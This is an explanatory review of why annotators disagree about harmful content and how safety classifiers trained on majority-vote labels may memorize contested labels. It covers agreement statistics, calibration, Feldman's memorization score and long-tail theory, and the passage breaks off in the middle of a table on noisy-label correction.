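# Annotator disagreement about harmful content and what safety classifiers memorize

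## How harm labels are made and what it means to memorize one

A safety classifier is a machine learning model that labels texts as harmful or not. Examples include hate speech detectors on social media and guard models, which check the prompts people send to a language model or the model's replies. Most safety classifiers learn, directly or indirectly, from the judgments of annotators, who read texts and record which ones they find harmful. Annotators often disagree, for reasons ranging from carelessness to real differences over what counts as harm, but the usual training data holds only one label per text. A classifier can learn to predict that label from similar texts, or it can store the label for that one text, which researchers call memorization. A contested item, a text that annotators labeled differently, is a natural candidate for memorization because similar texts may well have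 a different label.

### From a post to a label

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the usual way of making harm labels. The team gathered 20,148 English posts from Twitter and the social network Gab by searching for words on lists of abusive terms, so the dataset contains far more abuse than ordinary traffic does. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, received definitions and examples of three labels: hate speech, offensive and normal. In a pilot, 621 workers labelled 20 posts each, and the team kept the 253 who classified them accurately, which assumes that the pilot posts had right answers. Three annotators then labelled each post in the dataset, and the majority decided. This produced 5,935 hateful posts, 5,480 offensive ones and 7,814 normal ones. On the remaining 919 posts, all three annotators chose different labels, and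 the team left those posts out of its analysis.

If two annotators call a post hate speech and a third calls it offensive, its hard label, the single recorded answer, is hate speech. Its soft label is the share of annotators who chose each answer: 0.67 for hate speech, 0.33 for offensive and 0 for normal. A post that all three called hate speech gets the same hard label. A classifier trained on hard labels therefore gets no information about whether annotators disagreed, or whether a dissenter considered the post offensive or normal.

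Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. Posts that received three different labels had been removed, so each remaining disagreement was a 2-1 vote, and majority rule discards about 7,500 votes, or one in six. In the test data, one annotator dissented on 68% of the posts with the majority label "offensive" and 36% of those with the majority label "normal". Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, object to the convention of collecting three annotations per text and taking a vote, because researchers then construct a ground truth out of disagreement.

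Three votes are also a small sample of opinion. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a post hate speech and 40% would call it offensive, the majority of a random panel of three will choose "offensive" about 35% of the time. Even if 90% would choose the same label, the panel will split in 27% of cases. A soft label of 0.67 is therefore a rough estimate of annotator opinion. A 2-1 vote may reflect a deep division, a rare opinion or, as Muhumuza and colleagues concede, one annotator who misread the post.

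### How much agreement, and is the rest noise?

Raw agreement flatters a dataset, because two people who label at random will sometimes match. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out the standard corrections. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement one would expect by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, and copes with missing annotations. All of them equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

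Mathew and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46 for HateXplain, and the figures above nearly reproduce it. All three pairs of annotators agree on a unanimous post, one pair agrees on a 2-1 post, and no pair agrees on a three-way split. If 2-1 votes are as common in the rest of the data as in the training posts, about 64.5% of pairs agree. If annotators labelled posts at random in the proportions of the final labels, about 34.2% of pairs would agree. Correcting for this chance agreement gives (0.645 − 0.342)/(1 − 0.342), or 0.46.

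It is harder to say whether 0.46 is good. Mathew and colleagues note that it is well above the values for other hate speech datasets, but James warns against fixed cut-offs because the coefficients depend on the task and on how common each label is. Suppose two annotators each mark 5% of texts as harmful and agree on 92% of them. Their kappa is only about 0.16, because they would agree on 90.5% by chance.

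People may call low agreement label noise, which means that recorded labels differ from an assumed true label, but that assumption is disputed. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) divides variation in labels into signal, meaning plausible differences of judgment, and noise, meaning annotation error. It also points out that people reason in a circle when they take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then use the subjectivity to explain the disagreement. The explanation for disagreement can change completely depending on what counts as the true label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models annotation data in two ways. If there is one true label for everybody, ambiguous items are roughly nine times more likely to have a wrong label, though the measure of ambiguity comes from the annotation patterns. Most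 disagreement reflects stable habits of the annotators when the standard is each annotator's own self-evaluation.

HateXplain also contains mistakes, or at least labels that experts reject. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts where a classifier's output differed from the recorded label, and judged 335 of the labels problematic. They reviewed only these posts, so the count doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset, and their judgments are also opinions about contested material.

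### From a label to a decision

Mathew and colleagues put 80% of the posts with a majority label into a training set and divided the rest between tuning and testing. One of their classifiers was BERT, a pretrained English language model, with an added layer that gives a probability to each of the three labels. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the target for label $k$ and $p_k$ the classifier's probability. With a hard label, one target is 1 and the others are 0, and the loss keeps falling until the classifier is certain. It pushes toward certainty on a 2-1 post exactly as it does on a unanimous one. With the soft label from the example, the loss is lowest when the classifier answers 0.67, 0 and 0.33. BERT's accuracy on the test posts was 69.0%, measured against majority labels, so an answer that matches the dissenting annotator counts as an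 error.

An operator uses a threshold to turn the score into an action, for example by blocking everything above 0.8 and letting the rest through. A useful threshold requires graded scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons in text before its verdict and puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. Production guards have to keep false alarms rare, but at a false-positive rate of 1% this model kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful texts it catches.

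Calibration is the match between a model's stated probabilities and the frequencies they should predict. The common measure is the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

One sorts the $N$ predictions into bins by confidence, then weights the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $b$ by $n_b$, the number of predictions in that bin. A bin with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7 has a gap of 0.2.

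For contested items, a classifier's measured calibration depends a good deal on whether its probabilities are compared with hard labels, which record only the majority view, or with the annotators' votes. Suppose a classifier assigns a 0.99 probability of hate speech to each of a hundred posts with 2-1 votes, and matches the majority on 99 of them. Its calibration is perfect against the hard labels but off by about a third against the votes. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) compares a model's probabilities with the votes on 142,658 comments and finds a calibration error of 0.25. Where the model reports a 0.97 probability of toxicity, on average 0.49 of the annotators agree. The model was not trained on labels from that dataset, so memorizing them is an unlikely cause of its overconfidence.

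*Safety-Flag* (2026) tests language models as moderators against recorded labels. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error, 0.127, but missed the largest share of harmful texts, so better calibration does not guarantee better accuracy.

### The memorization score

None of these quantities shows whether a classifier stored a label. For that one has to ask what it would have answered had it never seen the item. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned the question into a definition. Let $A$ be a training procedure, $S$ a dataset, and $x_i$ an item in it with recorded label $y_i$. Then

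$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $h$ is a trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without item $i$. The probabilities arise because training involves chance, for instance in the model's starting weights. The first term is the inclusion probability, the chance that a model gives the recorded label after training with the item. The second, the exclusion probability, is the same chance after training without it. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized when the difference exceeds some fixed value such as 0.5.

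Here are three invented posts, all with the recorded label "hate speech":

| Inclusion probability | Exclusion probability | Score | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | memorized |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | learned from other items |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | not learned |

When the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.40, nearly all models trained on the post give the recorded label, while most models trained without it give a different one. At 0.95 and 0.90, models almost always learn the label from the rest of the data, so leaving the post out would change very little. At 0.30 and 0.25, most models give a different label even after training on the post. The last two posts both score 0.05, although models nearly always give the recorded label for one and usually don't for the other, so readers need to look at the two probabilities separately.

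Unlearned items score low in practice too. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) applied the same subtraction to whole documents, using next-word prediction accuracy instead of a label. Easy documents scored low, and so did the hardest ones, because even models trained on them predicted them badly. The team therefore plotted the sum of the two accuracies alongside the difference.

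Computing the score exactly takes too many training runs for most datasets. A standard deviation of 0.1 requires about a hundred training runs without each item, or about 1.5 million for HateXplain's training set. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) reduced the number of runs by training a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. For every item, they compared the models that included it with those that did not, so they could use the same models for every item. However, the resulting estimate describes training on 70% of the data, where an item has fewer similar neighbours. They also used a lower cut-off, 0.25, to identify memorized examples.

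Large networks fit almost everything they train on, so the inclusion probability is usually close to 1 and the score is roughly one minus the exclusion probability, as Feldman and Zhang observe. The score then mostly reflects how hard the label is to predict from the other items, which is another reason to report both probabilities. A high score also doesn't distinguish an unusual post with a sensible label from an ordinary post with a wrong one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says that researchers often conflate the two.

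### Overfitting, keywords and recitation

Overfitting usually means that a model does much better on its training data than on new data. Feldman shows that the expected gap between training and test accuracy equals the expected mean memorization score over the dataset. If BERT had reached 95% accuracy on HateXplain's training posts, against its 69% on test posts, the mean score would be about 0.26. That mean could come from scores near 1 on a quarter of the posts or from a mild effect across all of them, and it would not be enough to determine whether contested posts were responsible.

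Memorization can hurt accuracy on new data, but it can also help when a rare example represents others like it. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image an extra random label and penalized the network when those labels could be predicted from its internal features. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but fell on the smaller CIFAR-100.

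Reliance on keywords is nearly the opposite of memorization, although the two can look similar from the outside. The top three words that HateXplain's annotators highlighted as reasons for the hate speech label occur in 30% of all hateful posts. A classifier that applies the label to any post containing one of these words will label most of those hateful posts correctly whether or not it trained on them, so their memorization scores are close to zero. It will also mislabel friendly posts that reclaim the words and miss hateful posts that avoid them. Such a classifier has learned a bad general rule, although Fortuna and colleagues describe this as overfitting to tokens.

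With language models, "memorization" often has a different meaning. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) defines the verbatim kind as exact reproduction of training text, and a classifier with three possible answers cannot reproduce a post. For both kinds of memorization, a correct output proves little without a comparison. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) prompted the language model OLMo 2 32B with passages from Wikipedia. When the ending was only ten tokens (words or pieces of words) long, the model completed unseen passages word for word about 24% as often as passages from its training data, because the unseen endings it completed were predictable. The matched unseen passages serve as a baseline, as the exclusion probability does for labels.

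There is reason to expect contested labels to raise the memorization score. If panels of three often return different majorities for similar posts, the other posts are a poor guide to any one recorded label, and the exclusion probability should fall. The score rises only if training then raises the inclusion probability. The classifier may instead fail to learn the post's label, or the majority labels may follow an easy pattern after all. Memorization may also make the classifier brittle. The plainest sign of brittleness is a label flip, a change in the classifier's decision after a rewording that keeps the meaning. A classifier that stored a label for one exact wording might well classify a paraphrase according to the patterns in the other posts. But contested posts may also flip just because their scores lie near the threshold, so researchers who attribute flips to memorization have to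 measure both probabilities and the flips on the same posts.

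## Studies of annotators: why people disagree about harm

The reason annotators disagreed about a label partly determines whether a classifier can predict it from other posts. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three sources of disagreement: annotators may misunderstand the task or do it carelessly, the text or the policy may be unclear, or annotators may hold different values. Mistakes call for training and quality checks, an unclear policy needs rewriting, and a conflict of values requires a decision about whose views should count. The last two often overlap, because clarifying a vague rule usually means choosing between values.

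### What each source predicts

Careless mistakes are close to random, because an annotator may click the wrong button on any post and different annotators will do so on different posts. A misread instruction, however, produces systematic errors. For example, an annotator who thinks the task is to rate the user instead of the chatbot will mark every conversation in which the user is abusive.

When a text or policy is unclear, annotators disagree mostly about particular kinds of item. If a policy bans offensive language without mentioning quotation, for example, they will split on posts that quote slurs to condemn them. Some will settle on one reading and stick to it, while others will be unsure and choose differently each time. If annotators disagree because their values differ, the same people will consistently dissent on the same kinds of content and feel sure of their answers.

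In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) distinguish disagreement caused by error from disagreement caused by opinion, based on whether more information would reduce it. Extra context, expertise or time should reduce the first kind but not the second. Asking the same person twice is a less reliable test than it seems, because a rater who gives a new answer a year later may have changed their opinion.

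A single label per post doesn't show whether annotators made mistakes or sincerely disagreed. If every annotator has a 30% chance of mislabeling posts of a certain kind, a random panel of three will record the wrong majority label on about 22% of them. If nobody makes mistakes but 30% of annotators sincerely hold the minority view, that view will also win the vote on about 22% of the posts, and which posts those are will depend on who is on each panel. The hard labels look the same in both cases, and in neither can a classifier predict from the text which posts got the unusual label. Telling the cases apart requires data that identify the annotators, because sincere dissenters are the same people every time, while mistakes are spread across annotators. Systematic disagreement between people can therefore produce random-looking labels, which a classifier can fit only by memorizing them.

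### Mistakes and misread instructions

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected enough ratings per item that the results depended less on chance than they would with a small panel. They used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, balanced by age and ethnic group, to judge the chatbot's last reply in every conversation on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. They then removed 19 raters (15%) for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. A companion set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States.

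The remaining 104 raters called the reply safe in just over 60% of their ratings and unsafe in 33%, and were unsure in 6%. A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to even one question, which magnifies the effect of mistaken "yes" answers. A rater who wrongly answers "yes" 2% of the time on each of 16 questions will mark 28% of harmless replies as unsafe.

Safety experts had labelled the same conversations, and the majority of the raters disagreed with them on 34%. Random slips can't explain this, because even if each rater had a 30% chance of error, a majority of 104 raters would be wrong less than once in 50,000 conversations. Experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened on only 4%. The crowd may have had a more lenient standard, or it may have known the rules less well than the experts, who write the rating guidelines. Aroyo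 and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design.

Oesterling and colleagues used these 350 conversations to work out what each rater was reacting to. They had a language model mark which concepts from a fixed list each conversation contained, such as a false factual claim or a chatbot changing the subject. For each rater, they then fitted a short list of rules, which they call an annotator policy model. Each rule is a combination of concepts that leads that rater to answer "unsafe", and a conversation that matches no rule counts as safe. As a check, they had a language model label texts twice, told once to treat weapons as safe and once to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules recovered the difference. On a safety dataset called BeaverTails, the rules reproduced between 71% and 91% of labels that had not been used to fit them,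 though those labels came from five language models and the dataset itself, not from individual human raters.

The comparison with rules fitted to the expert labels showed that some raters had misread an instruction. They marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user had written, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot dodged a harmful remark without rejecting it, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these objections to an unclear policy, which did not specify whether a dodge was good enough.

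They illustrate each pattern with one conversation, which doesn't show how common the pattern is. They also appear to have included the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues removed. A rule can only make a conversation unsafe, so rules that a rater has and the experts lack can only show where the rater is stricter than the experts. But in most of the conversations where the crowd and the experts disagreed, the crowd was more lenient, which none of these three patterns explains.

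### How much disagreement clear rules remove

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested the effect of detailed instructions. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second group decided whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but got only a short definition.

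| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Disagreement was 6% when annotators followed detailed guidelines and 26% when they gave their personal opinions. The short definition made no useful difference. Annotators in the control group also disagreed on much the same posts as those who gave their opinions, so they probably relied on their own views. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, cite similar results from earlier work: an alpha of only 0.29 among annotators who had seen Twitter's definition of hateful conduct, and a kappa of 0.46 between two expert moderators.

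People can apply a rule they dislike, and their agreement then reflects the rule rather than a shared opinion. So three quarters of the original disagreement wasn't necessarily confusion.

Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive instructions, which tell annotators to apply a given rule, from descriptive instructions, which ask annotators what they think. They want dataset makers to choose between the two openly. A company that enforces its own content policy needs prescriptive labels. Disagreement then means that an annotator made an error or that the guidelines have a gap, and the company can fix either. Outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them. But somebody has to decide which belief to write into the guidelines, and marginalized people may have no say. Good guidelines are also hard to write and apply, and they never cover everything.

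Descriptive labels suit researchers who want to know how opinion varies, or a company that wants to know how many users would accept a moderation decision. But a representative survey of opinion takes dozens or hundreds of raters per item, and the labels alone don't distinguish an honest minority view from an error. Reducing the labels to a majority vote discards the variation they were collected to record. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset creators don't choose between surveying opinion and applying a consistent rule, so their labels serve neither purpose.

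Even prescriptive datasets usually don't record the reason for a label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each text. This would help later readers tell a misapplied guideline from a missing one.

### Doubt or conviction

Another way to separate the sources is to ask annotators how sure they are. Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*, analysed ratings from 43 people who read 90 German sentences about women while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The participants rated the hatefulness of each sentence from 1 to 7 and their confidence in that rating from 1 to 5. For every rating, the team measured how far it was from the average of everyone else's. They then standardized the figures for each person and divided the ratings into four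 groups:

| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the other raters | 1,137 | 775 |
| Far from the other raters | 881 | 570 |

Annotators were confident when they rated a sentence that called women psychologically unsuited to complex work, but their ratings were often far apart. They tended to be hesitant about the claim that the gender pay gap has nothing to do with sexism, and to disagree widely about it too.

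People were no less sure of the ratings that differed from everyone else's. About 61% of the ratings far from the others came with higher confidence, against 59% of the ratings close to them. If doubt caused most of the disagreement, people should have been less confident in the outlying ratings, so this result favours real differences of opinion over uncertainty, at least for these sentences. However, a person who misreads a sentence may also be confident.

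Readers fixed their eyes more often on sentences they went on to rate as hateful, and they looked back more when they were less confident. No eye measurement predicted how far a reader's rating would be from the others, which is unsurprising because readers don't know what the other participants will answer.

### How much an annotator's background explains

If values drive much of the disagreement, annotators' backgrounds may help explain it. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues examined this in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022). According to Röttger and colleagues, the study collected toxicity ratings from 641 people on 15 posts and showed that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Fifteen posts are enough to show that groups differ, but too few to estimate how much of all disagreement that difference explains.

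In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied more items and many more traits. They had a language model rewrite 5,692 requests at eleven levels of harm and chose 150 of the resulting prompts, mostly from the middle levels, where they expected disagreement. One hundred people in the United States rated every prompt from 0 to 100, for a total of 15,000 ratings. They also answered questions about their background, moral values, empathy and experience with AI.

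Features of the prompts, such as a risk to children, explained 27.3% of the variance in the ratings. Traits of the raters explained 2.3%, or 6.9% once the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, and raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. Li and colleagues point out that rater traits could not have explained a large share of the variance, because most of it lies between prompts. The 2.3% is a share of all variation in the ratings, so rater traits must explain a larger share of the disagreement between raters.

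Each person's ratings were also fairly consistent. When the team gave GPT-4.1 a hundred of one person's ratings, its predictions of that person's ratings for the other 50 prompts were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 points when it was given the average ratings instead. Some of the disagreement is therefore systematic, although part of the improvement may come from learning how high that person's ratings tend to be overall.

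Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, estimated how much raters' backgrounds explain the differences between them. They analysed eight datasets with a statistical model that estimates each rater's general strictness and each item's severity. Age, gender and, where known, ethnicity explained about 5% of the differences in strictness on average. A rater's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values, also explained about 5%. Cultural zones improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets even when the model already included demographics. Together, demographics and cultural zones left roughly nine tenths of the differences in strictness unexplained.

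Groups that differ little on average can still disagree about particular items. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four quadrants, by whether their values are more traditional or secular and more focused on survival or self-expression. They classed about 10% of items as culturally sensitive, meaning that exactly one quadrant would probably consider the item unsafe. For instance, all five raters from one quadrant objected to a comment about the Catholic Church, but none of the eight from another did.

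Some of the evidence is weaker. A quadrant needed only three raters to count, and by the paper's formula an item qualifies as sensitive if two of three raters in one quadrant object and none of three in another do. With a stricter threshold, the share of sensitive items falls to about 3%.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, seem to set a limit on what any such grouping can explain. They studied polarization, in which ratings form two or more separate peaks, in two datasets with about five raters per comment (one from Sap and colleagues) and in the two DICES datasets. For each comment, they looked for a group of at least three raters whose ratings form a single peak. They reason that if no such group exists, no way of dividing the raters, by any known or unknown trait, can explain the polarization. Ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 are an example, because every group of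 three or more has a gap. They found many such comments in the datasets with small panels and none in DICES.

That contrast is weak evidence about values. DICES raters had only three possible answers, and any five answers on a three-point scale include three that form a single peak, so the DICES result follows from the definition. On a longer scale, five ratings may fail the test just because they are few and scattered. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest that small panels may lack members of the group that would explain the split, and they recommend up to 20 raters per item.

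Their other, more informative analysis compares polarization within a demographic group to polarization within random groups of the same size, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the 350 DICES conversations, the only significant scores were −0.04 for Black raters and 0.07 for Asian raters. The paper's formula and explanation imply different meanings for a positive score, but the effects are small either way.

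Some polarization cannot be attributed to annotators' backgrounds, but cultural differences still matter because background shifts average strictness and changes the answer on some items. Most of the variation in strictness, however, is between individuals with similar backgrounds, so there is no reason to expect that balancing a panel by demographics will capture most disagreement. Personality may account for a little of this variation. Sang and Stanton found that both age and personality were related to how 170 annotators judged hate speech.

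### From annotators to classifiers

Annotators' agreement, harm ratings and self-reported confidence don't show whether a classifier trained on their labels would be accurate, overconfident or likely to memorize those labels. Li and colleagues compared their study's ratings with the output of WildGuard, an existing guard model. WildGuard's probabilities differed from the ratings by 36 points on average, little better than the 39 points for random scores. But WildGuard had not trained on these ratings, so the comparison measures its accuracy and can't show memorization.

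Alaçam and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each annotator, leaving out ten people who had too few ratings in some of the four groups. To test the effect of giving confident dissent less weight in training, they cut the weight of those ratings to 30%. A standard BERT model's F1 score, which combines missed hate and false alarms, fell from 0.574 to 0.544. The score rose to 0.628 when they instead reduced the weight most for the most extreme of those ratings. With at most 90 sentences per annotator, neither change is strong evidence. The scores also measure accuracy only on sentences outside the training set, so they don't show whether the classifiers memorized their training labels.

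How a team assigns annotators to posts also affects what a classifier learns. If the same few people label the whole dataset, all the labels will reflect their shared standard, and a classifier can learn it as a general rule. It could learn a bias against a dialect this way without memorizing any posts, and then misjudge new posts by people who speak it. If the annotators change from post to post, the same opinions may produce labels that a classifier can only memorize or fail to learn.

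## Theory: what a model should do with a contested label

If similar posts get different labels because of who happened to be on each panel, there is a limit to how well any classifier can predict those labels. When 60% of possible raters would call a post harmful, the 35% chance that a panel of three records "not harmful" is the chance that at least two of its members hold that view. With $q = 0.4$ for the share of raters who do, it is

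$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352.$$

Larger panels reduce this figure slowly, to 31.7% for five raters, 24.7% for eleven and about 2% for 101. If 90% of raters would call the post harmful, a panel of three records the minority view only 2.8% of the time.

### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose fresh panels of three label many new posts by majority vote, 60% of the population considers each post harmful, and a classifier answers "harmful" on a share $s$ of them. The classifier has no information about who sits on each panel, so its expected accuracy is $0.648s + 0.352(1-s)$. The maximum is 64.8%, reached when it always answers "harmful". That classifier agrees with most of the population on every post, so low measured accuracy on contested posts is weak evidence that a classifier learned a bad rule. If a test set has 80% of its posts at 90% support and 20% at 60% support, the maximum expected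 accuracy for the whole set is about 91%.

The ceiling doesn't apply to posts the classifier trained on, because it can memorize their labels. If it fits every recorded label on posts with 60% support, its inclusion probability is 1 and its exclusion probability averages at most 0.648, so the mean memorization score is at least 0.352. These bounds hold only if each post gets a new random panel, since a classifier can learn a fixed panel's habits and exceed the ceiling.

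The ceiling also depends on what counts as a correct answer. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) separates three cases. If the correct answer is the label given by one randomly chosen annotator, the lowest possible error on an item is $1 - \max_y p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the share of annotators who would choose label $y$. That is 40% for the post above. If the correct answer is the majority vote of three annotators, the lowest possible error for that post is 35.2%, and it shrinks as the panel grows. If the classifier must output probabilities, its best output is the shares themselves.

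A classifier can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between annotators is not a ceiling on its accuracy. If 60% of raters call a post harmful, two random raters agree on it only 52% of the time, but a classifier that always answers "harmful" agrees with a random rater 60% of the time.

Estimating the ceiling from real votes is hard because small panels often miss disagreement. If 60% of annotators would give a post the same label, a panel of three is still unanimous 28% of the time, and the post then appears to have no unavoidable error. Averaged over all such posts, three votes give an estimated unavoidable error of 24%, when the true figure is 40%. Annotator mistakes also cause some disagreement, which raises the estimate. Inoshita therefore reports a range. On 10,753 texts with five offensiveness labels each, a public classifier had an error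 of 33.2%, of which between 41% and 64% was unavoidable, depending on the estimation method. The classifier had not trained on that dataset, so a better-adapted one would have less avoidable error. On an emotion dataset with about three labels per text, the estimated unavoidable share ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%.

### Why it can pay to fit a rare post

Feldman showed that ignoring labels that don't fit the pattern, as was traditionally advised, can reduce accuracy. The argument, known as the long-tail theory, models data as a mixture of a few common subpopulations and a great many rare ones. Each subpopulation, such as posts that use a particular phrase, has one true label.

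Suppose a training set of $n$ posts contains exactly one example of some phrase. The phrase may occur in roughly one of every $n$ posts, in which case the next $n$ posts will probably contain it again and its label is useful. Or it may be a hundred times rarer, and the label will hardly ever matter. One example looks the same in both cases. A learner that refuses to store the useless labels must therefore also refuse the useful ones. For labels without errors, Feldman proves that

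$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{single examples not fitted}),$$

where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared once in the training data. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that appeared twice, three times and so on.

Ignoring examples that are the only one from their subpopulation can raise a learner's error rate substantially. Feldman takes 50,000 training examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. In a task with two labels, a learner that guesses at random on those subpopulations has an error rate 4 percentage points above the optimum of 8.5%. But if every subpopulation is either common or extremely rare, with none near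 a frequency of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, ignoring single examples adds almost no error.

The theorem extends to labels that may be wrong. The penalty for not fitting a single example is then multiplied by a margin, the probability that the recorded label is correct minus the probability of the next most likely label. If we provisionally treat the majority view in the population as the truth, and the learner has no other information about a post, the majority label from three raters is right 64.8% of the time when that view has 60% support, and the margin is about 0.30. At 90% support the margin is 0.94. Fitting the label is still the best guess in both cases, but the benefit is about a third as large on the contested post.

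Evidence from similar posts can change whether a classifier should fit a contested label. Suppose similar posts imply an 80% probability that a post is harmless, but its recorded label is "harmful". If such labels are right 97.2% of the time, the label raises the probability of harm from 20% to 90%, and the classifier should fit it. If they are right 64.8% of the time, the probability rises only to 32%, and the classifier should keep predicting "harmless". Under this theory, a classifier should therefore memorize a contested label only when it has little other evidence. Feldman makes the same distinction between mislabelled examples of rare kinds and those with many correctly labelled neighbours.

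Real posts rarely recur word for word, so a stored label is useful only if it also changes the classifier's predictions for related posts. Feldman calls this effect coupling and argues that neural networks are likely to show it because they tend to treat inputs with similar internal features alike.

Later work mostly supports the idea. Becker and colleagues suppressed memorization on a version of ImageNet with classes of deliberately unequal size, and the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Larger classes improved only some of the time. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare features can also help models handle new combinations of them. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the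 Granular Long-Tail* describes an information-theoretic proof that near-optimal accuracy requires memorizing single examples. It also cautions that it is unclear how far the proof's settings resemble ordinary datasets, and that memorizing errors may hurt when there are many of them.

### Noisy labels on common and rare posts

Feldman's result for noisy labels covers only items that appear once. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, extended the analysis to items that appear $l$ times in a training set of size $n$. One can think of the appearances as $l$ similar posts. Each item has one true label and its own error rate, and each appearance gets its own noisy label.

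Liu defines memorization differently from the memorization score. A model memorizes an item if its answers reproduce the mix of recorded labels, so that with two "harmful" labels out of three it answers "harmful" two thirds of the time. The extra error from doing this is at least about

$$0.4 \cdot \frac{l(l-1)}{n(n-1)} \cdot w \cdot r,$$

where $r$ is the share of the item's recorded labels that are wrong and $w$ is the share of all data that comes from items with a frequency close to $l/n$. The bound assumes a large dataset in which no item is very common. With $w$ and $r$ fixed, doubling the number of appearances roughly quadruples it, so memorized errors on common items do the most damage to overall accuracy. For an item that appears once the bound is zero and therefore uninformative, but Feldman's theorem still applies and gives a cost of order $1/n$.

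Common items are also the easiest to repair. A standard method, loss correction, uses the known error rate of the labels to undo their average effect on training. With two labels and the same error rate $e$ in both directions, it amounts to replacing the recorded share $s$ of "harmful" labels by

$$\frac{s - e}{1 - 2e},$$

cut off at 0 and 1.

Suppose a common insult that really is harmful appears in 101 training posts, and a rare, harmless phrase that members of a group use among themselves appears in three. For both, 60% of raters choose the right label, so the majority vote of three raters is wrong 35.2% of the time. About 65% of the insult's labels will be "harmful", and the correction turns 0.65 into 1. The correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction only if most of the 101 labels are wrong, which happens in about one dataset in a thousand.

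For the three posts with the in-group phrase, the outcome depends heavily on luck:

| Wrong labels out of three | Chance | Error if memorized | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 44.3% | 33% | 0% |
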